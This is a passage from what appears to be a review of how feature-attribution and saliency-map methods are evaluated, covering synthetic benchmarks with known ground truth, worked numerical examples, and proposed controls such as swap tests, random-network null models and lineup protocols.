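| Method B: 1, 1, 3, 5 | 10, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 32 |

Method A gets the best score, although it ranks the most important patch third. With four patches, a researcher could discover this by trying all 24 orders, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many orders to try. The score also depends only on the order of the patches, so a map that gave the first patch a thousand times its real contribution would score as well as a correct one.

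Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike any the network was trained on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth warn in *FunnyBirds* that this can make a network behave unexpectedly. A picture of a cat with grey holes in it may get a low score because the network has lost the evidence it was using, or because the holes themselves disrupt its processing. Some researchers fill the holes with a generative model, and others add similarly damaged examples to the training data. According to Hesse and colleagues, neither approach had made the test images match the training images exactly.

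### Combining many measures

If every measure has flaws, a researcher might hope that they cancel out across many measures. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 measures to 17 explanation methods. With several networks and datasets, including three-dimensional scans and point clouds, this makes 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and the others concern how stable or simple the explanations are.

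The table shows how five of the methods ranked among all 17 on image data. Remove and Debias is a newer variant of deletion. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Remove and Debias | Average rank on all 11 faithfulness measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7.5 |
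| Guided backpropagation | 10 | 8 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 14.7 |

Guided backpropagation came last on Remove and Debias but first on two of the measures not shown. Its average is almost the same as that of integrated gradients, so the average alone doesn't show how much its rank depends on the measure.

Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The measures agreed this closely on expected gradients for every combination of image dataset and network, but never on occlusion. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice in many situations because it was consistently near the top for both faithfulness and stability.

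They also say that their benchmark compares methods but doesn't assess how faithful any one of them is. If all 17 methods missed what a network relied on, one would still rank first. Agreement between measures doesn't rule this out, because many measures alter the input in similar ways and could share the same errors.

### A climate problem built from a formula

Researchers need a problem with a known attribution to find out whether the best method is also right. Mamalakis and colleagues built one that resembles predicting a region's climate from sea temperatures. They generated a million artificial maps, each with 458 points covering the world's oceans. The value at each point is an anomaly, the difference from the usual temperature for the season. The anomalies follow a normal distribution in which any two points are as strongly correlated as in real monthly observations.

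They then calculated a response for each map as a sum of one function per point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

A function of this form is called additively separable. Each $C_i$ consists of straight pieces with different slopes, so a warm anomaly at a point can have a stronger effect than a cold anomaly of the same size. Neighbouring points have similar functions. Every $C_i$ is zero when the anomaly is zero, and no other point affects it, so the contribution of point $i$ relative to a baseline of normal temperatures everywhere is unambiguously $C_i(x_i)$.

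A two-variable example shows how explanation methods can differ from the correct explanation. Let $F = x^2 - 3z$, with $x = -1$, $z = 2$ and a baseline of zero. The output is $1 - 6 = -5$.

| | $x$ | $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Gradient | −2 | −3 | – |
| Input times gradient | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −6 | −5 |

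The gradient for $x$ is negative, even though $x^2$ adds 1 to the output, because raising $x$ from −1 towards zero makes $x^2$ smaller. Input times gradient has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be, because it applies the slope at $x = -1$ to the whole distance from zero. Integrated gradients uses the average slope, which is −1, and multiplies it by the distance of −1 to get 1. Occlusion sets $x$ to zero, which changes the output from −5 to −6, so it also gives 1.

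Mamalakis and colleagues trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. It explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the response on the test maps. A linear regression explained 65%, so the problem is clearly non-linear. They then ran each explanation method on every test map and correlated each heatmap with the true contributions.

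| Explanation method and model | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad, network | about 0 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion, network | about 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation with the z-rule, network | about 0.8 |
| Input times gradient, linear regression | about 0.55 |

In one test map, the eastern tropical Pacific raised the response, but the gradient there was negative. A viewer who checked only whether the heatmap highlighted that familiar region could have accepted the explanation.

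The gradient measures sensitivity, and Mamalakis and colleagues say it may be suitable for that, so the result doesn't mean it is a bad method. But a scientist who read a gradient map as showing contributions would have learned almost nothing correct about them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which revealed the copyright tags in the horse photographs, starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. The z-rule gives unit $i$ the share

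$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i$$

where $R_j$ is the amount that unit $j$ in the layer above has received, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ feeds into unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$. In networks with ReLU units, the result is the same as input times gradient.

The shares can become extremely large when $z_j$ is close to zero. To avoid this, the αβ-rule treats positive and negative inputs separately. A common version, with α = 1 and β = 0, ignores the negative ones. All the ratios are then positive, so every share has the same sign as the network's output, and no feature can appear as evidence against a positive output.

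The version with α = 1 and β = 0 can give a positive score to a feature that lowered the output, as an invented network shows. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. One hidden unit computes $x_1 + x_2 = 6$, another computes $x_2 = 1$, and the output is the first minus three times the second, or 3. The true contributions are 5 for $x_1$ and $1 - 3 = -2$ for $x_2$, and the z-rule gives both correctly. The version with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the second hidden unit, assigns the whole output to the first, and divides it in proportion to that unit's inputs, so $x_1$ gets 2.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.5.

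The same thing happened in the climate problem. In one map, the Atlantic lowered the response, but this version of the method showed the Atlantic raising it. Over the whole test set, the method's heatmaps matched the size of the contributions, regardless of sign, better than they matched the positive contributions alone, so it mixed up the signs throughout. The problem disappeared when Mamalakis and colleagues applied the method to a linear model, so a test on a simple model would not have revealed it.

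### Circles and squares

In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues built a test for convolutional networks. Each picture contained circular and square frames, and the network had to decide which shape covered more pixels. Relative to a blank picture, every pixel of a square frame counts for "square" and every pixel of a circular frame counts against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time.

For the example pictures, they reported these correlations with the truth:

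| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, composite rule | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, z-rule | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, α = 1 and β = 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Three of the methods that had shared first place in the climate problem were now well behind. All three depend on the gradient, which gets noisier as networks get deeper, an effect known as gradient shattering. The composite rule did best, although it includes the rule that did worst by itself. It uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the version with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers.

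Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which set the pixels of the frames to zero, and adjusted the network's first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation gave these pixels no attribution, so their maps mostly showed the edges of the frames. Giving no attribution to zeros had helped these methods on the original pictures, because the background there was zero and contributed nothing.

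The ground truth is less certain here than in the climate problem. A white pixel counts for or against "square" depending on the pixels around it, so the answer isn't a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. A network might recognise a square by its corners and estimate its size from the distance between them. A faithful heatmap would then be brightest at the corners, and the test would count this as an error.

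### A network that learned another formula

The same doubt applies to the climate problem. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion are exact for any additively separable function. If the network had learned $F$ perfectly, both would have had a correlation of 1 with the truth, apart from rounding errors. Their correlation was 0.8, so the shortfall must come from differences between the network and $F$. Mamalakis and colleagues expected such differences and generated a million maps to keep them small.

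A network can explain 99% of the variance and still divide the credit among its inputs very differently from the formula, probably because neighbouring sea temperatures are correlated. Suppose the anomalies at two points each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the formula is $y = 2x_1$. A network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ instead has an error of $x_1 - x_2$, which has a variance of 0.02. The variance of $y$ is 4, so the network explains 99.5% of it, even though half of its answer comes from $x_2$, which the formula doesn't use. A faithful heatmap would highlight both points and would therefore score worse on the benchmark.

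A faithful method could therefore score at most about 0.8 in this test. Small differences between methods near that level can't show which is more accurate. The large gap between these methods and the gradient is still reliable evidence of a difference in accuracy, because no plausible difference between the network and the formula would explain it.

Generating uncorrelated temperatures would reduce the problem, as Mamalakis and colleagues mention, but make the maps less realistic. *XAI-Units* (2025) removes the problem by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted models. This could in principle work for the climate formula too, since ReLU units can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. But a handcrafted network may compute its output in an unusually tidy way. This matters for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, whose results depend on the steps inside the network as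 well as on its output.

### Pixels that help without predicting anything

The benchmark in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) also deals with correlations between features. Its images show T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces. In the simplest of its four tasks, a T appears near one corner or an L near the opposite one. In another, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels are correlated, or a photograph from ImageNet.

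Smoothing the noise creates suppressor variables, which are features that have no relationship with the label but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose the brightness of one pixel is $A = s + n$, where $s$ depends on the label and $n$ is the lighting in the room. A background pixel shows only the lighting, so $B = n$. $B$ alone carries no information about the label, but the model can subtract it from $A$ to get $s$ without the noise.

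Clark and colleagues consider a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label or they designed the task to make it important, so they count attribution to a suppressor as a false positive. They ran 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model and measured, among other things, the share of attribution that fell on the shapes. In most cases, the scores were lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise.

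They also scored an edge detector that used no information about the models. With smoothed backgrounds, it beat nearly all the explanation methods on two of the four tasks, including the one with moving shapes. The shape has many sharp edges and a smooth background has few, so an edge detector mostly marks the shape. Tracing the most visible object works well whenever that object is the expected answer, even in a synthetic benchmark. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the task with moving shapes, because they had to make the shapes very conspicuous for all the models to learn it.

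Whether the lower scores are a fault in the methods depends on what an explanation is for. The model that computes $A - B$ uses $B$, and setting $B$ to zero would change its output from $s$ to $s + n$, so a faithful explanation should highlight $B$. Clark and colleagues reply that people often expect highlighted features to be related to the label. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of tissue, for example, may conclude that the patch is related to the disease. Their benchmark is a good test of whether that conclusion is safe, but a faithful method can score lower on it.

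Suppressors also complicate tests with backgrounds that seem irrelevant. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The paper counts any attribution to the background as an error because the background can't predict the shape. This is reasonable for these images, but a background that doesn't predict the label can still affect what a network computes.

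### Removing a bird's beak

FunnyBirds, the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, derives the correct explanation from the trained network instead of the data. It consists of pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible combinations. A program draws the birds, so it can redraw one without its beak and show whatever was behind the beak.

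The training set also contains birds with missing parts. A bird without a beak may fit several species, and the network learns to treat all of them as equally correct. Because the network has been trained on such pictures, deletion tests no longer have the problem of unnatural inputs. The beak's importance is how much the species' score falls when the beak is missing. This measurement is valid even if the network has learned something odd, such as identifying every species by its feet.

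Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. They scored each from 0 to 1 on whether it found all the relevant parts, whether it ranked them correctly by importance, and whether its explanations for different species highlighted different parts. The table shows the average of these scores for two methods.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
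| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

A researcher who tested only VGG-16 would have chosen Grad-CAM by a tiny margin. BagNet got the best overall score, although people had struggled to use this model's built-in heatmap explanations in the experiments by Kim and co-authors. All the methods were weakest at ranking the parts by importance, though they tended to find the important regions.

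Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time only approximates how a network works. Suppose a network recognises a species if either the beak or the tail is visible. Removing only one changes nothing, so both would get an importance of zero, although the network needs at least one of them to recognise the bird. Hesse and colleagues suggest that one number per part may be too crude a description of the network.

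### How the definition of truth picks the winner

When features interact, several attributions can be defensible, as in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$. An additively separable benchmark has no interactions, so its correct attributions are hard to dispute. But it can't be used to judge how well methods work on photographs, where pixels do interact. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that their formula may not represent more complex physical systems.

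A benchmark that does include interactions has to choose a rule for calculating the correct contributions, and that rule can favour particular methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes a variant of input times gradient and tests it on tables with 20 features. For its two non-linear tasks, it calculates the correct contributions by multiplying the input by the slope of the known function. By that rule, the correct contribution of $x$ in the earlier example $x^2 - 3z$ would be 2 and not 1, so input times gradient would be exactly right and integrated gradients would be wrong.

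Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended the idea behind FunnyBirds to other kinds of data in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and their outlines into time series that record the distance from the centre. They also made a tabular dataset with three features, each taking one of 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

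The main score measures how much an explanation overlaps with the known correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the highest scores for each kind of data. RISE, which scored highest on time series, hides random parts of the input many times and records how the output changes.

| Data | How the truth is measured | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | removing a part of the bird | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.38 |
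| Time series | removing a part of the bird | RISE | 0.52 |
| Tables | lowering a feature by 0.01 | gradient | 0.98 |

The gradient was nearly perfect on the tables but had no correlation with the truth in the climate problem, because the two tests define truth differently. The table test lowers a feature by 0.01 and records the change in the output, which is almost the same as measuring the slope. In the example $x^2 - 3z$, lowering $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02 and lowering $z$ by 0.01 raises it by 0.03, the same ratio as the gradients of −2 and −3. The table test therefore defines truth as sensitivity, while the climate problem defines it as attribution. Integrated gradients scored only 0.64 on the tables because it measures attribution.

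Even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on the score used. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap of the six methods, at 0.29. But on a score for how well a method separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93, and the gradient was no better than chance. LIME first used a program that divides the picture into regions, which separated the bird from the background, so it found the bird but did not identify the parts that mattered.

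*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed 16 image benchmarks with a synthetic ground truth and found that they also disagree on which explanation method is best. Twelve of the 16 train a network to detect some element and assume that its location is the correct explanation. Only FunnyBirds measured the ground truth on the trained network. The review found that most of the benchmarks were designed without analysing earlier ones, which may be why the disagreement had gone largely unnoticed.

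These results don't support a general ranking of explanation methods, but they can help someone who has a similar network and knows what they want to measure. For example, a climate scientist who wants to know how much each input contributed to a fairly shallow network's output, relative to a baseline of normal conditions, has good reason to prefer integrated gradients to the plain gradient.

### From synthetic pictures to photographs

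It is harder to say what these tests predict about natural images. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic pictures, with textured birds and photographs as backgrounds, and their results hardly changed. They explain that the networks learned to ignore these distractions. The networks could do this because the backgrounds were unrelated to the species. In ordinary photographs, cats often appear on sofas and boats on water, so the background can help a network identify them.

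One of the weaknesses reappeared in more realistic data. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network, almost twice as deep as the one for circles and squares, to count atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. The heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z-rule were too noisy to draw conclusions from. The composite rule highlighted winds near the atmospheric rivers that experts had marked. But the correct attribution was not known, so this is again a judgement of plausibility, and the network was right only 62% of the time.

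Some benchmarks use real photographs and control only their arrangement. The review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describes mosaics that combine photographs of different classes in a grid. An explanation for "cat" should highlight the square with the cat photograph, whether the network uses the cat or a sofa in the same photograph. Researchers can make mosaics from their own data without retraining the network. But they can't use a mosaic to check whether the method highlighted the right part of the cat photograph. Mosaics also have the problem of unnatural inputs, since the network has seen only single photographs.

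Hesse and colleagues recommend testing new methods on both synthetic data and natural images. A failure on synthetic data is often easier to interpret than a success. When layer-wise relevance propagation showed the Atlantic with the wrong sign, Mamalakis and colleagues could trace the error to a term in the formula, and the same term is present when that rule is used on photographs. A good score shows only that a method worked for one kind of function and network. However, Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark stricter than the real task could lead people to reject a method that would have worked well for them.

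## Controls that let a visual impression be refuted

Most researchers who want to explain a network can't use synthetic data. They have real photographs of birds or scans of patients, for which nobody knows the correct attribution, so someone will end up judging heatmaps by eye. This can still help if the heatmap only suggests a hypothesis and a separate experiment tests it. Lapuschkin and co-authors, for example, cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph to test whether the network relied on it.

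Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and object only to research that stops there. They want researchers to state a specific hypothesis and the result that would contradict it, to measure effects instead of inspecting pictures, and to run controlled experiments with people if the explanation is meant to help people. They also suggest being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

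They show how to strengthen a hypothesis with an example about selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. "Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function" can't be refuted, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but the test is weak because some such neurons might exist by chance. A better version predicts that switching them off will lower accuracy. The strongest predicts that switching off curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves in combinations of neurons, and specifies which result would favour it.

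### Testing whether a network uses the beak

Suppose a heatmap is brightest on a bird's beak, and a viewer concludes that the network recognises this bird by its beak. The claim "the beak is important" is too vague to test. The prediction "if the network uses the beak, the heatmap will highlight it" could prove false, but a method that traces edges might highlight any beak, whether or not the network uses it.

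A researcher could cover a bird's beak in an image and measure the loss of accuracy. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) does something similar with the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs. It ranks the annotated body parts with the help of Grad-CAM and masks the highest-ranked one. Accuracy fell by 12.36 percentage points with an existing training method and by 9.11 with the paper's own. This is a reasonable way to compare two training methods, but it would need a control to show that a network relies on one particular part, because masking another patch of the same size might also lower accuracy.

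A sharper test needs two species that differ mainly in the beak. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak have identical sets of most likely attributes in this dataset, but according to a birdwatching website, the grosbeak's beak is bigger and heavier. A birdwatcher would therefore expect a network to use the beak, but it might not. In one setting, the bird classifier in *Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition* (2021) gave almost no weight to legs, tail and beak, contrary to experts' definitions of the species.

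The claim is now that this network tells buntings from grosbeaks by the beak. To test it, the researcher replaces each bunting's beak with a grosbeak's, scaled to fit, rather than covering it with a grey patch, which would be unlike anything in the training data. For the same reason, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the background with one from another photograph in the dataset instead of blacking it out or blurring it, and leaves the bird unchanged.

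Two controls are necessary. Pasting in another bunting's beak shows how much harm the editing alone does. Pasting in a same-sized patch of grosbeak wing shows whether any piece of a grosbeak would have the same effect. The table gives invented results for 100 photographs of buntings that the network had classified correctly.

| Pasted into the photograph | Changed to "grosbeak", network 1 | Changed to "grosbeak", network 2 |
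|---|---|---|
| A grosbeak's beak | 70 | 12 |
| Another bunting's beak | 5 | 10 |
| A patch of grosbeak wing | 8 | 14 |

Before editing any images, the researcher writes down that the claim fails unless editing the grosbeak's beak changes at least 30 more predictions than either control does. The claim holds for network 1 and fails for network 2, regardless of how strongly the heatmaps highlighted the beaks.

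These photographs should not include the ones that suggested the claim. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes using the same data to choose a question and to answer it, which statisticians call double dipping. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) offers a correction for regions selected by a heatmap. But it tests whether the region differs from the same region in a reference image, not whether the network used it.

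Even a successful swap can't show whether the beak's size, shape or colour matters, because it changes all three together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem inside a translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. Only examples that separate the two can show which it represents. For the birds, this would mean pasting in a heavy beak with the bunting's colours.

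The swap also tests the network, not the explanation method. A method that highlights every beak, whether or not the network uses it, would be right about network 1 by luck. To test the method, the researcher could train another network on photographs with randomly exchanged beaks, so that the beak no longer helps it classify the birds. If a swap test confirms that this network ignores beaks, a faithful method should not highlight them.

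The last part of the framework is human verification. The researcher could show people the heatmaps, ask them which edits will change the prediction, and compare their answers with those of people who saw only the photographs. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies that asked people to predict a model's behaviour. Saliency maps did not improve predictions in the study by Chandrasekaran and co-authors, and improved them only weakly in the study by Alqaraawi and co-authors.

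### Semantic match

*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to address confirmation bias without editing any images. In its example, a clinician sees a heatmap highlight fat in a liver, recognises fatty liver, and may assume that the network does too. An earlier paper, *Semantic match* (Cina, Rober and colleagues, 2023), described this as a possible mismatch between the explanation and the viewer's understanding of it.

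The viewer first has to write the interpretation down in the form "if A, then B". A describes the cases the hypothesis covers, and B describes what their explanations should look like. For a network that judges whether a road is safe, A could be that the photograph contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing. B could be that at least 80% of the attribution falls inside a box around the crossing.

The simplest score is the share of A cases for which B is true, but this treats 79% as a failure and 80% as a success. The proposal therefore adds two measures. Both start from a reference explanation $e_c$, taken from a case that fits the hypothesis, and use a distance $d$ between explanations. The first is the median distance:

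$$\mathrm{MD} = \mathrm{median}_i\; d(e_i, e_c)$$

It is small if most explanations resemble the reference. The second measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case that fits the hypothesis lies closer to the reference than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ideally, explanations resemble the reference when, and only when, the hypothesis holds.

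Cinà and colleagues tried this with SHAP on four datasets. The first was a table with three features and a known formula, in which a negative $x_1$ raises the output whenever $x_3 = 0$. They hypothesized that SHAP would give $x_1$ a positive contribution in such cases. The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance of 0.20 seemed too large. It had included $x_2$, which the hypothesis doesn't mention. Without $x_2$, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. The correction makes sense, but they made it after seeing the result, a freedom that a fixed plan would remove.

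In the second experiment, a network judged with 91.5% accuracy whether the single red rectangle in a picture was big or small compared with the other coloured rectangles. The hypothesis that the red shape receives at least 10% of the attribution had a high AUC and a small median distance, as did the hypothesis that it receives less than 5% when the prediction is correct. Cinà and colleagues concluded that the red shape receives little attribution in all the pictures. Even together with the biggest and smallest shapes, which help determine the right answer, it tended to receive less than half of the attribution. They took this as proof that the network relies on spurious correlations.

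Two opposite hypotheses both did well, which is a warning sign. B is a statement about the attribution, and the distance comes from the same attribution, so a high AUC shows that maps with a large share of attribution on the red shape differ from maps with a small share. That is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that the network used the shape. The share also depends on size, since a map of random speckle would give about 4% to a shape that covers 4% of the picture. Removing the shapes that shouldn't matter and rerunning the network would have tested the conclusion directly. Similar doubts apply to the third experiment, on photographs of vehicles and animals, where the objects received a substantial share.

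The fourth experiment is more convincing, because the researchers knew in advance how the two models differed. They trained one BERT model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage, and another on questions whose answers were spread evenly across the sentences. Many explanations of the first model gave about half of the attribution to the first sentence, while most explanations of the second gave it about 10%. These measurements alone would have been enough to identify the biased model.

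Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the attributions are at least somewhat faithful. If SHAP misrepresents the network, a good match isn't reliable evidence about the network. The procedure stops a viewer from generalising from a few appealing maps, but it can't replace an intervention.

The proposal has had little effect so far. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, which defends explanation methods. They argue that confirmation bias calls for better training and techniques, and point out that many researchers misuse p-values but that this is no reason to abandon significance tests. Their article reports no new experiments, and no later study seems to have applied the measure.

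### Random networks as a null model

A median distance of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained network would have produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this comparison for explanations in general, not just the probes described earlier. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that suits the explanation and compares its value for the trained network with its values for randomised copies, as before. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network scores better than every copy.

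The choice of $T$ determines what the test means. For attributions, the paper suggests using as $T$ the correlation between each feature's attribution and the measured effect of changing that feature. But a perfectly faithful method would score 1 on the trained network and on every random copy, because it would describe each of them correctly. The copies would all tie with the trained network, so the p-value would be 1. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful.

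The share of attribution on the beak is a more useful statistic for the claim about beaks. Suppose it is 30% for the trained network and at most 12% for any of 20 random copies. The researcher may conclude that the architecture and the photographs alone rarely produce such a map, so training made a difference. This doesn't establish that the network relies on the beak. Guided backpropagation maps also depend partly on trained filters, so they could pass this test too.

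Researchers can use other null models to test narrower questions. Randomising only one block of layers shows whether the result depends on that block. Comparing with a partly trained copy shows whether the result appears only late in training. The paper recommends that researchers report which null model they used. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

### A check that the explanation can't adapt to

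A test is also worthless if the explanation method has learned to pass it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about a recent method for explaining language models that uses two adapted copies of the model. One copy describes an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point) in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

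An accurate reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts, first that the state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstruction may need only the first part. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

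They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and co-authors, who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's internal features suggested that it first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this change would probably not have produced that answer.

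Šekrst and Geld require an independent check, meaning one that could refute the explanation and that the explainer could not have adapted to during training. Judging SmoothGrad maps by eye fails this requirement if someone also chose the noise level by eye.

Fraser-Taliente and co-authors, who developed the method, already advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they support their own case studies with other evidence. In one case, according to a description, the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, and got "mouse" about half the time. They also found that removing true claims about the input text harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. So the score depends at least partly on whether the claims are true, although the trend was noisy and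 they didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that independent checks are missing where people most want the tool. If an auditor suspects that a deployed model has a hidden goal, nobody has a record of the true goal to compare with the description.

### A protocol for judging heatmaps

People's judgements can also serve as a test if the conditions allow them to be wrong. Researchers have used most of the following controls separately, but nobody seems to have tried all of them together on heatmaps.

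| Step | Bias it addresses | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the images at random | Choosing flattering examples | A small sample can miss rare shortcuts |
| Hide the names of the methods | Preferring a famous, new or home-made method | Viewers still prefer what they expected to see |
| Mix in decoy maps | Accepting any map that traces the object | Decoys may stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as noise |
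| Fix the question and the pass mark beforehand | Lowering the standard after seeing the results | The standard may suit one method |
| Include models that violate expectations | Judging by what is believable | Planted shortcuts may be easier to see than natural ones |

Hiding the methods' names would have prevented participants in the earlier study of conflicting explanations from choosing a method for its theory or publication date. An experienced viewer can still recognise Grad-CAM by its coarse blobs, however, and hiding names does nothing about expectations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its researchers, when they tried out explanations before their study, thought highly of those that highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves and were "disappointed and frustrated" by the others. Zhao and colleagues found that the style of display can also sway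 viewers, so all maps should use the same style.

The decoys can follow the lineup protocol from statistics, which hides one plot of real data among $m-1$ plots of data simulated under the null hypothesis (*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, 2023). If the real data are no different from the simulated data, a viewer picks the real plot with probability $1/m$. Lineups in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) usually have 19 decoys. In one example, 11 of 73 people picked the real plot, compared with about four expected from guessing among 20 plots, and the reported p-value was 0.0171.

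For a heatmap, the decoys could come from 19 randomised copies of the network, using the same photograph and explanation method. Suppose 20 people each judge a different lineup of one real map and 19 decoys. Guessing would produce four or more correct picks only 1.6% of the time, but three or more 7.5% of the time. If people can't pick out the trained network's map, how convincing it looks is no evidence of what the network learned. If they can, they may only have noticed that it was less noisy, so some decoys should be equally tidy, such as the output of an edge detector.

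Participants shouldn't be able to rule out decoys by their subject alone. *ConEx* (2026) shows participants a highlighted concept and five randomly selected candidate explanations, all from the same class, so recognising the class doesn't help them tell the candidates apart.

Setting the pass mark in advance matters because people can easily weaken a claim after it fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical thresholds before the analysis so that a failed claim couldn't be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". It credits the thresholds with exposing the unwelcome result that, near the end of training, a common estimate of how much each part of a network matters ran opposite to the measured effects. For heatmaps, researchers should ask a question whose answer they can check, such as which of two networks relied on the background, rather than whether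 the heatmap looks reasonable.

To test whether viewers can tell from a map that a network relies on the background, the researcher needs a network that does, which swapping backgrounds can confirm. Viewers see maps for this network and for one that doesn't, made from the same photographs, and say which is which. If the explanation method outlines the bird whichever network it is explaining, they will have to guess. But they may also fail because they misread correct maps. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, people don't always recognise that a model has relied on forbidden features such as image captions. Including a few maps drawn from the measured effects of the swaps would show whether the viewers can read a correct map.

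### Costs and the freedom to explore

These controls take work. Swapping beaks requires someone to mark the beak in every photograph, and most datasets have no such marks. A lineup needs 20 maps where a paper would normally print one, and a model that violates expectations has to be trained separately. The review of saliency maps also found that working with the maps can slow people down and overload them, including experts. The Dallas experiment required a lot of human effort to answer a single question.

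Comparison with random networks takes less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that it needs no retraining and that 20 copies can be enough. Several of the other null models need at most one run of the network.

A more serious objection is that rules like these would stifle exploration. Nobody would have written down in advance that a horse classifier might be relying on copyright tags, and a strict protocol might have discouraged researchers from examining its maps without a hypothesis.

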